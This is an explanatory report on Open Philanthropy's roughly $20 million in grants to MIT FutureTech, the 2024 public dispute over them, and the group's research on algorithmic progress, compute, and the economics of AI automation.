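# Open Philanthropy's grants to MIT FutureTech and the research they produced

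## The grants, their stated purpose and the dispute over their size

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies what drives progress in computing and artificial intelligence, and how that progress affects the economy. Its director, Neil Thompson, has a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics. He works at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, and at the Initiative on the Digital Economy, a group in the Sloan School of Management. Between November 2020 and January 2025, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totaling about $20.3 million for Thompson's research. Most of the money went to building up the group.

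Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and "recommend" grants because the money belongs to someone else. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for the four MIT grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after all four grants had been made, and tied the new name to a plan to work for many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

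### The four grants

| Date | Amount | Term | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $550,688 | not stated | three named research projects |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | four years | new staff and a larger lab |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | four years | nothing beyond the general purpose |
| January 2025 | $3,600,000 (a gift) | not stated | nothing beyond the general purpose |
| Total | $20,339,360 | | |

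Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* lists the first grant at $275,344, which Open Philanthropy doubled in October 2021. The second grant was 24 times as large as the first after that increase, and makes up about 65% of the total.

In late 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its MIT grants showed no fifth award to Thompson. The list may be incomplete, because the grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, as Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. The $20.3 million total therefore covers only the published grants.

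According to *Neil Thompson*, a profile page from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, FutureTech has raised over $25 million and has more than 110 researchers. By that figure, the four grants make up at most about four fifths of the group's funding, and possibly much less, since $25 million is a minimum. MIT FutureTech also lists IBM, Accenture, the National Science Foundation, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a joint AI accelerator of MIT and the US Air Force as funders. Accounts date the group's founding to 2019, 2021 or 2022, most likely because Thompson already had a team when the large grant paid for a formal launch under the FutureTech name. That grant was apparently agreed in 2021 and is dated March 2022.

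### What Open Philanthropy said the money was for

The general purpose of all four grants is "modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing". Open Philanthropy named particular projects only for the first. Thompson's team would study how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect figures on how well machine learning methods perform and how much computing they use, and model what deep learning projects cost.

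Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If a model once needed 1,000 units of compute to reach some score on a test, and a better-designed model needs 100, methods have improved tenfold by this measure. To calculate this for real systems, a researcher needs a record of how well each one performed and how much compute its training took. The data-gathering project was meant to supply that record.

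The growth project uses the same quantity to study how much more the economy produces when algorithms improve by a given factor. The cost models concern firms that might use AI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, requires spending on data, computing and skilled staff, and a firm will only pay if it expects to save or earn more than it spends. A good cost model is therefore relevant to how fast AI spreads as well as what it can do.

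Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning after 2020. It added only that Thompson would use the $13.3 million grant to hire staff and expand the lab's work, and it gave no new reason for the 2023 grant or the 2025 gift. There is no public budget, list of expected papers, test of success or explanation of why the second grant was so much larger than the first. The three named projects belong to a grant that makes up less than 3% of the total funding.

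The three projects are still the only specific aims on record, and because the later grants repeat the general purpose word for word, it seems fair to judge the later work against them. They are a loose standard, though, because a grant to expand a lab leaves its director free to take up new subjects. The group's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, fits none of the three projects. This does not breach the published terms, but it does mean that such work needs some other justification.

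### Risk from AI, or growth from computing

Open Philanthropy filed all four grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". MIT described the same research differently. In *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, its announcement of the $13 million award, MIT CSAIL described the subject as "how progress in computing creates economic growth". The inspiration was Thompson's work on Moore's law, the 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year or two. Manufacturers are now running into physical and economic limits on shrinking transistors further, and Thompson wanted to know what happens to fields that had come to rely on cheaper computing, such as weather forecasting, oil exploration and machine learning. The announcement mentions risk to "our ability to sustain economic growth", but not catastrophe caused by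 AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* helps reconcile the two descriptions. Luke Muehlhauser, who was also the investigator for the first MIT grant, published the post in December 2020, a month after that grant. The post is about "transformative AI", meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and how a funder might improve the odds that it turns out well.

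Muehlhauser's difficulty was that nobody knew which nearer goals would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Such uncertainty lowers a grant's expected value. In one of the post's examples, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20. Muehlhauser therefore favoured, among other things, research that helps people learn how AI may develop and which goals are worth pursuing. The researchers did not need to worry about transformative AI or even be interested in it.

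On that reasoning, an economist who measures computing trends can be a sensible recipient, however MIT's press office describes the project. In a footnote to the post, Muehlhauser listed "MIT, for Thompson (2020)" among the grants that were more than 90% about AI governance, though he warned that these percentages were rough guesses. He also listed a 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues, almost certainly *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, among the work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, "presumably by only a very small amount". This is about the closest Open Philanthropy came to publishing a case for funding Thompson. But Muehlhauser was arguing for a type of research, at a time when the commitment was a few hundred thousand dollars, and he did not explain why such research at MIT deserved another $13 million.

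In a later essay, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that Open Philanthropy responded to this uncertainty in the early years by funding academic research and giving grantees a lot of freedom. They now group forecasting and the study of AI trends under "visibility", the effort to see new capabilities coming. FutureTech's work would fit there, though they did not name it.

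### The missing review

A search of Open Philanthropy's annual reviews for 2020 to 2024 and its main essays on AI grantmaking found no assessment of what the MIT grants achieved. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky did not mention the first grant and reported that the organisation had temporarily set aside its impact evaluation work. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger spent half a sentence listing the MIT research among the major AI grants, without assessing it. Berger did not mention the research in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

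*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) mentions the MIT grants neither among the year's successes nor in its section on lessons learned, which includes slowness over lead poisoning and regret about paying for a grand conference venue near Oxford. In the following review, Berger praised a different grantee, Epoch AI, for tracking AI. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and computing, and it has worked with Thompson on algorithmic progress.

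Open Philanthropy makes hundreds of grants a year and describes only a handful in its annual reviews, so a grant's absence from a review is weak evidence either way. Its staff may well have judged the work in private, and they renewed their support twice after the large grant. But outsiders have to start from the research itself to judge whether the money was well spent.

### The dispute of 2024

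In 2024, after Open Philanthropy had made three grants totalling $16.7 million, people in the effective altruism movement argued publicly about them. Effective altruists try to find the uses of money and time that do the most good, and Open Philanthropy is the largest funder of their organisations, so a large grant with little explanation was bound to attract attention.

The critic who began the argument claimed to have read most of Thompson's research and could not see why it was a good use of the money. The critic cited *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which Muehlhauser had apparently found helpful, and a 2024 paper that modelled the cost of computer vision systems. The critic thought the first was flawed and the second was irrelevant to existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. One commenter pointed out that Thompson's citation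 record was modest at the time and joked that $17 million would pay for one person to write about the future of computing for at least 70 years. Another could see the 2020 grant as a reasonable gamble, but not the two that followed.

Peter Slattery, a FutureTech researcher who disclosed ties to the group, gave the fullest reply. He argued that these were not "AI safety" grants because they funded the study of trends and impacts, which matters for safety but does not address it directly. He also said that the money was to be spent over several years, so much of the research had not yet been published or even begun, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded either of the two papers being criticized.

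The critic had a fair answer about the label, since Open Philanthropy itself put the grants under risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser's post supports a position between the two. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund research on nearer-term and more ordinary questions, but only if it had a decent chance of improving how transformative AI turns out. It is therefore fair to ask whether the research is relevant to that outcome, even if no single paper has to mention it.

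Slattery's point about the two papers rests on their funding statements, the notes in which authors name who paid for the work. Another commenter observed that neither statement acknowledged Open Philanthropy. Funding statements are the best public evidence for linking a grant to a result, but authors rarely say how much each funder gave. A missing name is also weaker evidence than a present one, because a grant that pays for a lab's staff can contribute to papers that never mention it. Still, the critic had presented the two papers as what $16.7 million had bought, and on this evidence that was wrong.

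The same standard also weakens the defence. Slattery argued that rigorous work from a respected university reaches people whom other AI research does not, and mentioned the media coverage and the citations in policy documents, including the 2024 *Economic Report of the President*. If some of that attention went to papers that don't name Open Philanthropy, that part is evidence of Thompson's standing more than of what the grants added.

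One of the warmer defenders, who had once applied for an internship with the group, ranked a FutureTech paper on the cost of computer vision among the ten best recent papers on the economics of AI. Earlier studies had mostly surveyed people about which jobs AI could do, while this paper examined where AI would be cheaper than a worker. The defender doubted that expert AI forecasters would learn much from it, but expected economists and policymakers to gain more. The size of the grant also surprised him or her, because economics research is usually cheap.

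The grants' size seems less odd given the size of the group they funded. During the period when the 2022 and 2023 grants overlapped, they averaged about $4 million a year. Divided among 110 researchers, that is less than $37,000 each a year, which suggests that many are students, work part-time or are paid from other sources. The joke about one writer and 70 years doesn't account for the size of the group. But the critics were asking about the group's output, which headcount doesn't measure.

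They also compared FutureTech with Epoch AI, which by their count had received $9.1 million and was producing work that people in the field used all the time. The figure matches the three grants to Epoch that Open Philanthropy had published, which total $9,071,123. Epoch's funding has since overtaken FutureTech's. Coefficient Giving's 2026 update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch, more than three times the total of all four MIT grants. Muehlhauser was one of the two grantmakers who recommended it. The renewal is not necessarily a judgment on FutureTech, but it makes Epoch the funder's largest commitment to tracking AI.

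Slattery's plea for patience is also weaker now than it was in 2024, when the $13.3 million grant was around the middle of its term. The four-year term, counted from March 2022, ended in March 2026, and the group has published a good deal since 2024.

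## Measuring how much AI progress comes from algorithms and how much from computing power

Thompson was measuring improvements in algorithms before the large 2022 grant. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace how algorithms for standard problems, such as sorting a list, had become faster. About half the families of algorithms had barely improved, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways.

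Language models are programs that learn to predict text from huge numbers of examples. Researchers can't measure progress in them by counting steps, as they can with a textbook algorithm, so they have to infer it from how well real models perform. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Epoch AI led and Thompson co-wrote, Ho and colleagues used hundreds of published models to fit a formula linking each model's accuracy to its size, training data and date. They estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. Training compute rose about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period.

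An average like this doesn't show which inventions produced the progress. It also assumes that very small and very large models benefit equally from them, which FutureTech disputes in its main paper on the subject.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gain by experiment. They measured it as compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach a certain performance and a new method needs only C/f(C) to match it, the gain is f(C). A gain of 5 means the new method needs a fifth of the compute. Earlier studies mostly treated the gain as one fixed number. Writing it as a function of C allows for a scale-dependent innovation, a new method whose gain grows as more compute goes into training.

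The researchers began with a small, modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which Google introduced in 2017. They swapped individual parts for older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed, a procedure called ablation. The parts included the optimiser, which adjusts the model as it trains, and the positional encoding, which marks each word's position. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

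The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying published gains together gives too high a total. Gundlach and colleagues then used other researchers' estimates to account for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These factors raise the total to about 76, and Ho and colleagues' figure is 290 times larger than that.

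They argue that most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. At those rates, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grows 18-fold. Within the experiments, that advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Undoing four later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed its exponent.

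The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into model size. For ten times more compute, they recommended a model over five times larger but less than twice the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as "Chinchilla" after the model they trained. At large budgets, the older advice wastes compute, and the waste grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from switching to the newer rule and ran no experiment for it. They also assumed that developers followed each rule while it was the current advice, which is unclear for many models.

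They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Multiplying the gains gives 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = 3,386, which differs slightly from the published total because of rounding. On a logarithmic scale the gains add, so each change can be assigned a share of the total. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. The total gain is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

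The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. If developers invented nothing new and only trained mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year, measured progress against ordinary "dense" Transformers would be zero, because the mixture-of-experts models are always about twice as efficient. Measured against LSTMs, progress would be about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who projects forward a rate measured against an old method may be counting extra computing power as new ideas.

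It also means developers with small budgets have gained much less than those with large ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years.

The estimate's main weakness is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. No model had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the 2023 computing budget is roughly 100,000 times what the largest ones used. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper gave 6,930, about twice the revised figure. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling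 Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between them.

The exact total is therefore not very reliable. The claim that two scale-dependent changes made up most of it is more reliable, because it held in all the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried. The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that Ho and colleagues' method may overstate progress by a factor of about ten, which would put the true figure below 3,360.

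The paper's funding statement lists "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" as the funder of the work, and the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft as funders of two authors, Ana Trišović and Alex Fogelson. The final experiments took only three days on eight graphics chips.

### Compute and "secret sauce" in commercial models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading AI companies owe their position to private techniques or to having more computing power. They gathered the test scores and training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, much the kind of record that Open Philanthropy had set out to fund in 2020. The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Their regression splits each score into parts:

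log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds stretch the percentage scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder to make. By this equation, ten times more compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect covers methods that developers shared, the developer effect covers methods that a developer kept to itself, and the remainder covers whatever was specific to one model. Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for the latest models was 0.69, so shared progress since the earliest ones was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times more compute. But the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, which suggests that shared methods had stopped improving by mid-2024.

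Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, which accounts for 2.9. Shared progress accounts for 0.7 and company techniques for 0.3. The remainder is −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

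Much depends on the compute figure for GPT-4.5. It comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimates Mertens and colleagues call very uncertain. If the true number were a tenth of the estimate, compute would account for about 2.1 of the 2.5, still by far the largest part. Mertens and colleagues found the same broad pattern after removing all the site's estimates.

Developers do have "secret sauce", but it matters more away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains about a third of the variation in scores, the developer explains 14%, and the individual model explains nearly half. Even within one company, some models use compute over 40 times as efficiently as others. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

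"Small" means different things in the two papers, which may explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that small models had gained little in a decade. Their ablations used around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations, while Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold figure, used about 10^21.4, over 100,000 times more. The periods studied also barely overlap, since one ends in 2023 and the other begins in late 2022.

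The training methods differ as well. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the same collection of text and measured each model's loss. Companies select their data, fine-tune models for particular kinds of question and train small models to imitate large ones, all of which can raise a test score. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute figure appears to cover only the imitation training. If so, part of the 50-fold gain comes from compute that Nvidia had already used to train the larger model.

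The funding declaration in the secret sauce paper reads "Not applicable", and no statement connects the paper to Open Philanthropy's money. Thompson co-wrote it while FutureTech held the grants, and the acknowledgements thank seminar participants there.

For users, better algorithms mostly mean lower prices. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson tracked how the cost of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of the whole test because newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can be cheap per word but expensive per answer. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, notes that this is close to Epoch AI's estimate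 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The two estimates cover different years and measure different quantities, so the match may be partly luck. FutureTech researchers have also studied progress in Nvidia's chips.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

In the two main papers, Gundlach and colleagues argue that regulation or shortages of energy or chips could slow progress in algorithms as well as in computing, and Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress could slow significantly if growth in compute does. These warnings are the part of the research most obviously relevant to policy, and data from 2026 provide a partial test of them.

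In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The figures are for the models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR. The models' loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

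The warning of a slowdown is about what happens when compute stops growing, so a sudden acceleration does not necessarily contradict it. METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research in a series of larger training runs.

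If that is right, the episode supports FutureTech's account. Although OpenAI's researchers were presumably still having ideas, loss barely moved while pretraining compute stayed flat, then fell quickly once compute grew. GPT-4.5 also fits, since it was unusually large for its time and, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. The explanation is an outsider's guess, as gw acknowledged. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

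In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR collected seven public histories of algorithmic efficiency, from chess programs to image recognition, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One history came from nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a contest with models that small would miss some of the most valuable methods.

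The flat years at OpenAI also show that the warning leaves out progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Gundlach and colleagues study only pretraining, and Mertens and colleagues exclude reasoning models, so their results give little guidance on how far later training can make up for a stall in pretraining.

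Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total also leaves out gains from better data. They ran no experiments on data and judged it to be worth threefold at most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's published model recipe with each year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. Including the full 12-fold gain would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total to about 40,000-fold and cut the scale-dependent share from 88% to 68%. This is a rough estimate, because Patel and Han's period ends two years later and they judged models by test questions instead of loss.

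Patel and Han's comparison begins after Transformers had replaced LSTMs, so it does not challenge FutureTech's conclusion that this switch contributed most to past algorithmic progress. It is a stronger challenge to FutureTech's forecast, because progress could continue without much more compute if most recent gains come from better data and better data helps at any scale. But the experiments stop at 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than commercial models use, so they cannot establish that better data helps at commercial scale.

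Even where gains depend on scale, a slowdown might be mild. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considered a future in which AI systems rapidly improve their own methods while the supply of chips stays almost fixed. Davidson accepts that scale dependence makes this less likely, but guesses that companies compare each new model with their methods from a year or less before. Compute grows only a few-fold in that time, so it adds little to the measured gain. In an example with invented numbers, a company measures a gain of about threefold but would have measured 2.5-fold with compute held constant. The distortion is much larger when the comparison is with a decade-old LSTM. But if compute stayed fixed for many years, the losses would accumulate, because companies could not benefit from a method that helps only in runs 1,000 times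 larger.

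## Estimating what AI automation costs and how fast it will come

Better AI models change the economy only when firms use them, and firms do not automate a task just because a machine can do it. Economists had mostly studied AI exposure, a measure of which work tasks AI could technically do or speed up, regardless of cost. FutureTech's researchers also estimated the cost, and later asked experienced workers to judge language models' output.

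### When automation costs less than wages

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) assumed that a firm will automate a task with computer vision, AI that interprets images, if building and running the system costs less than paying people to do the work. They selected 414 visual tasks in non-farm businesses, such as checking products on an assembly line, from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of a system that matched that accuracy.

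| Part of the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Building the system | $1,765,000 for every task |
| Maintaining it | $242,840 a year for every task |
| Training data | rises steeply with the accuracy required |
| Computing for training | rises with the amount of data |
| Computing for daily use | rises with the hours of work replaced |

They added up these costs over an assumed life of five years, with yearly retraining:

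AI cost = building + data + training + Σ [(maintenance + new data) / 1.05ᵗ + (daily use + retraining) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

Here t is the year, from 0 to 4. The 1.05 discounts future spending by 5% a year, and the 1.22 accounts for falling computing prices. The cost of labour over the same five years is pay and benefits times the share of working time the task takes times the number of workers, discounted at the same rate.

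Their example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages. Including employee benefits, the savings come to about $95,000 over five years. Under the model's assumptions, engineering would cost $2.9 million. A firm would need about 150 bakers to cover that cost, not including data.

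Automating most visual work would likewise cost more than it saves. Visual tasks account for 1.6% of US pay, and automation would save firms money on tasks that make up only 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all US pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. When Svanberg and colleagues varied one cost assumption at a time, the 23% share never rose above 33%. It reached 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team together.

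These checks leave some doubt about the inputs. The engineering costs come from a single case study of a forecasting project that did not involve images. In addition, about 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, which is beyond the range of the data behind the cost formula.

Sharing a system between firms makes a much bigger difference. If one system could do a task for every firm in the country, automation would be worth its cost for tasks that account for 88% of exposed wages. Svanberg and colleagues expected this to take a long time, because a vendor would have to win over many firms, some of which would not want to share their data. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the model, therefore predicts significant disruption in tasks that are already worth automating, then a slower spread as costs fall or business models change.

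The funding statement credits the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, not Open Philanthropy, and one of the five authors worked for IBM. FutureTech's researchers still cited the study as a working paper in July 2026.

### Whether the cost model was worth having

The computer vision paper that the critic dismissed in the 2024 dispute is part of the same project as *Beyond AI Exposure*, the paper that a defender praised. Svanberg and colleagues took the formula for data costs in *Beyond AI Exposure* from the computer vision paper.

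The defender preferred the cost model to surveys of what AI could do, which treat a bakery's quality check like one in a factory with thousands of inspectors. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), who are outside the group, have since provided some support in *Beyond Exposure*. Their index, which includes the cost of AI and the productivity and pay of workers, accounts for almost 60% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. However, they inferred the costs of AI from adoption itself, which may explain some of the better fit. Svanberg and colleagues' own test on past unemployment was less impressive. Their measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk, against 10.7% for the best older measure, though theirs covered only vision.

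The critic also asked how the paper applied to language models. Svanberg and colleagues expected the same economics to apply, but conceded that language models transfer more easily between settings and that firms often have plenty of text to train them on. This is a serious gap in the paper, because the 23% result depends heavily on the cost of building a custom system. An office worker who pastes a document into a chatbot avoids nearly all of that cost.

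On existential risk, the defender argued that very fast growth could bring many dangerous inventions in a short time, and that power could shift if AI replaced labour as the main source of wealth. Both are reasons to want good forecasts of automation, but they concern AI that does much of the economy's work. A study of tasks worth 1.6% of pay is little help in predicting when that might happen, and its lasting contribution is probably its method.

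### Partial automation

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, dropped the all-or-nothing choice. In their model a firm decides how accurate a system to pay for, and people do whatever the system cannot. The firm minimises:

total cost = labour cost × [1 − δ × r(a)] + AI cost(a)

Here δ is the share of the task that is visual, a is the system's accuracy, and r(a) is the fraction of the visual labour that the system saves. To estimate r, Li and colleagues compared how much uncertainty the system removes with how much a competent worker removes. If a system narrows a long list of possible diagnoses to three, a radiologist has less left to decide. Li and colleagues based this approach partly on experiments from the 1950s, which found that people's reaction times rise in proportion to the uncertainty of a choice.

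Accuracy gets more expensive as it approaches perfection, so the cheapest option may be a system that does only part of the work. Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty to estimate how quickly costs rise. With a modest budget, AI could replace 80% of the visual labour in sorting images into two categories, but only 35% with 500 categories. AI could therefore do nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who mostly look for a few kinds of object, but less than half that of zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 species apart.

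If every firm built its own systems, automation would be cost-effective for work that accounts for 10.8% of exposed wages (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). That is less than half the earlier estimate of 23%, even though firms have more options in the new estimate. New data and cost estimates presumably explain most of the drop, so both figures are uncertain.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only if each firm pays for its own system. If the whole economy shared systems, automation would be worth its cost for 99.6% of exposed wages, and full automation would make up 95.8%. They treat this shared case as an upper bound, but it may be the better guide for language, since companies already sell the same language models to millions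 of customers. For vision, the choice between the two cases matters little because even the upper bound is below 4% of all US pay.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), a FutureTech team, tested how well AI does ordinary office work, which neither cost study measured. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, was first released in April 2026 and revised in July. They wanted to know whether AI takes over work abruptly or gradually. They acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy and "a technology company", which they do not name.

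The researchers studied this using the success-duration curve, which relates how long a task takes a person to how often an AI model completes it acceptably. A steep curve means a "crashing wave", in which a better model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. A flat curve means a "rising tide", in which each new model gets somewhat better at everything.

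The survey covered 6,648 O\*NET tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers per example, without being told that AI had written them. They gave 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would judge the work. An answer counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning the manager could use it without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time. Only 27% of answers got a 9, which meant the work was better than an average employee's.

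The fitted curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T))

T is the number of minutes a person would need for the task. Making a task ten times longer adds 1 to log₁₀ T and so lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. For example, a model with a 60% success rate (log-odds of 0.41) would succeed about 53.4% of the time (log-odds of 0.14) on a task ten times longer, a drop of only 6.6 percentage points. The researchers detected no decline with task length in about half of the occupational groups.

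Newer models did better on both short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if that trend continues, success rates will reach 88–97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. If success requires work as good as an average employee's, they project 85–96%.

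### The comparison with METR

Success rates fall much more steeply with task length in data from METR, the evaluation group. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. On that curve, a model with a 60% success rate would fall to about 34% on a task ten times longer.

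FutureTech's doubling time of 2.7 months is much shorter than METR's seven months because success rates in FutureTech's data fall only slightly as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08, and new models made that up in 2.7 months. With METR's slope, a doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.33, so at the same rate of improvement models would take almost 11 months to make it up. Measured in log-odds, METR's seven months therefore means progress about one and a half times as fast as in FutureTech's survey. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

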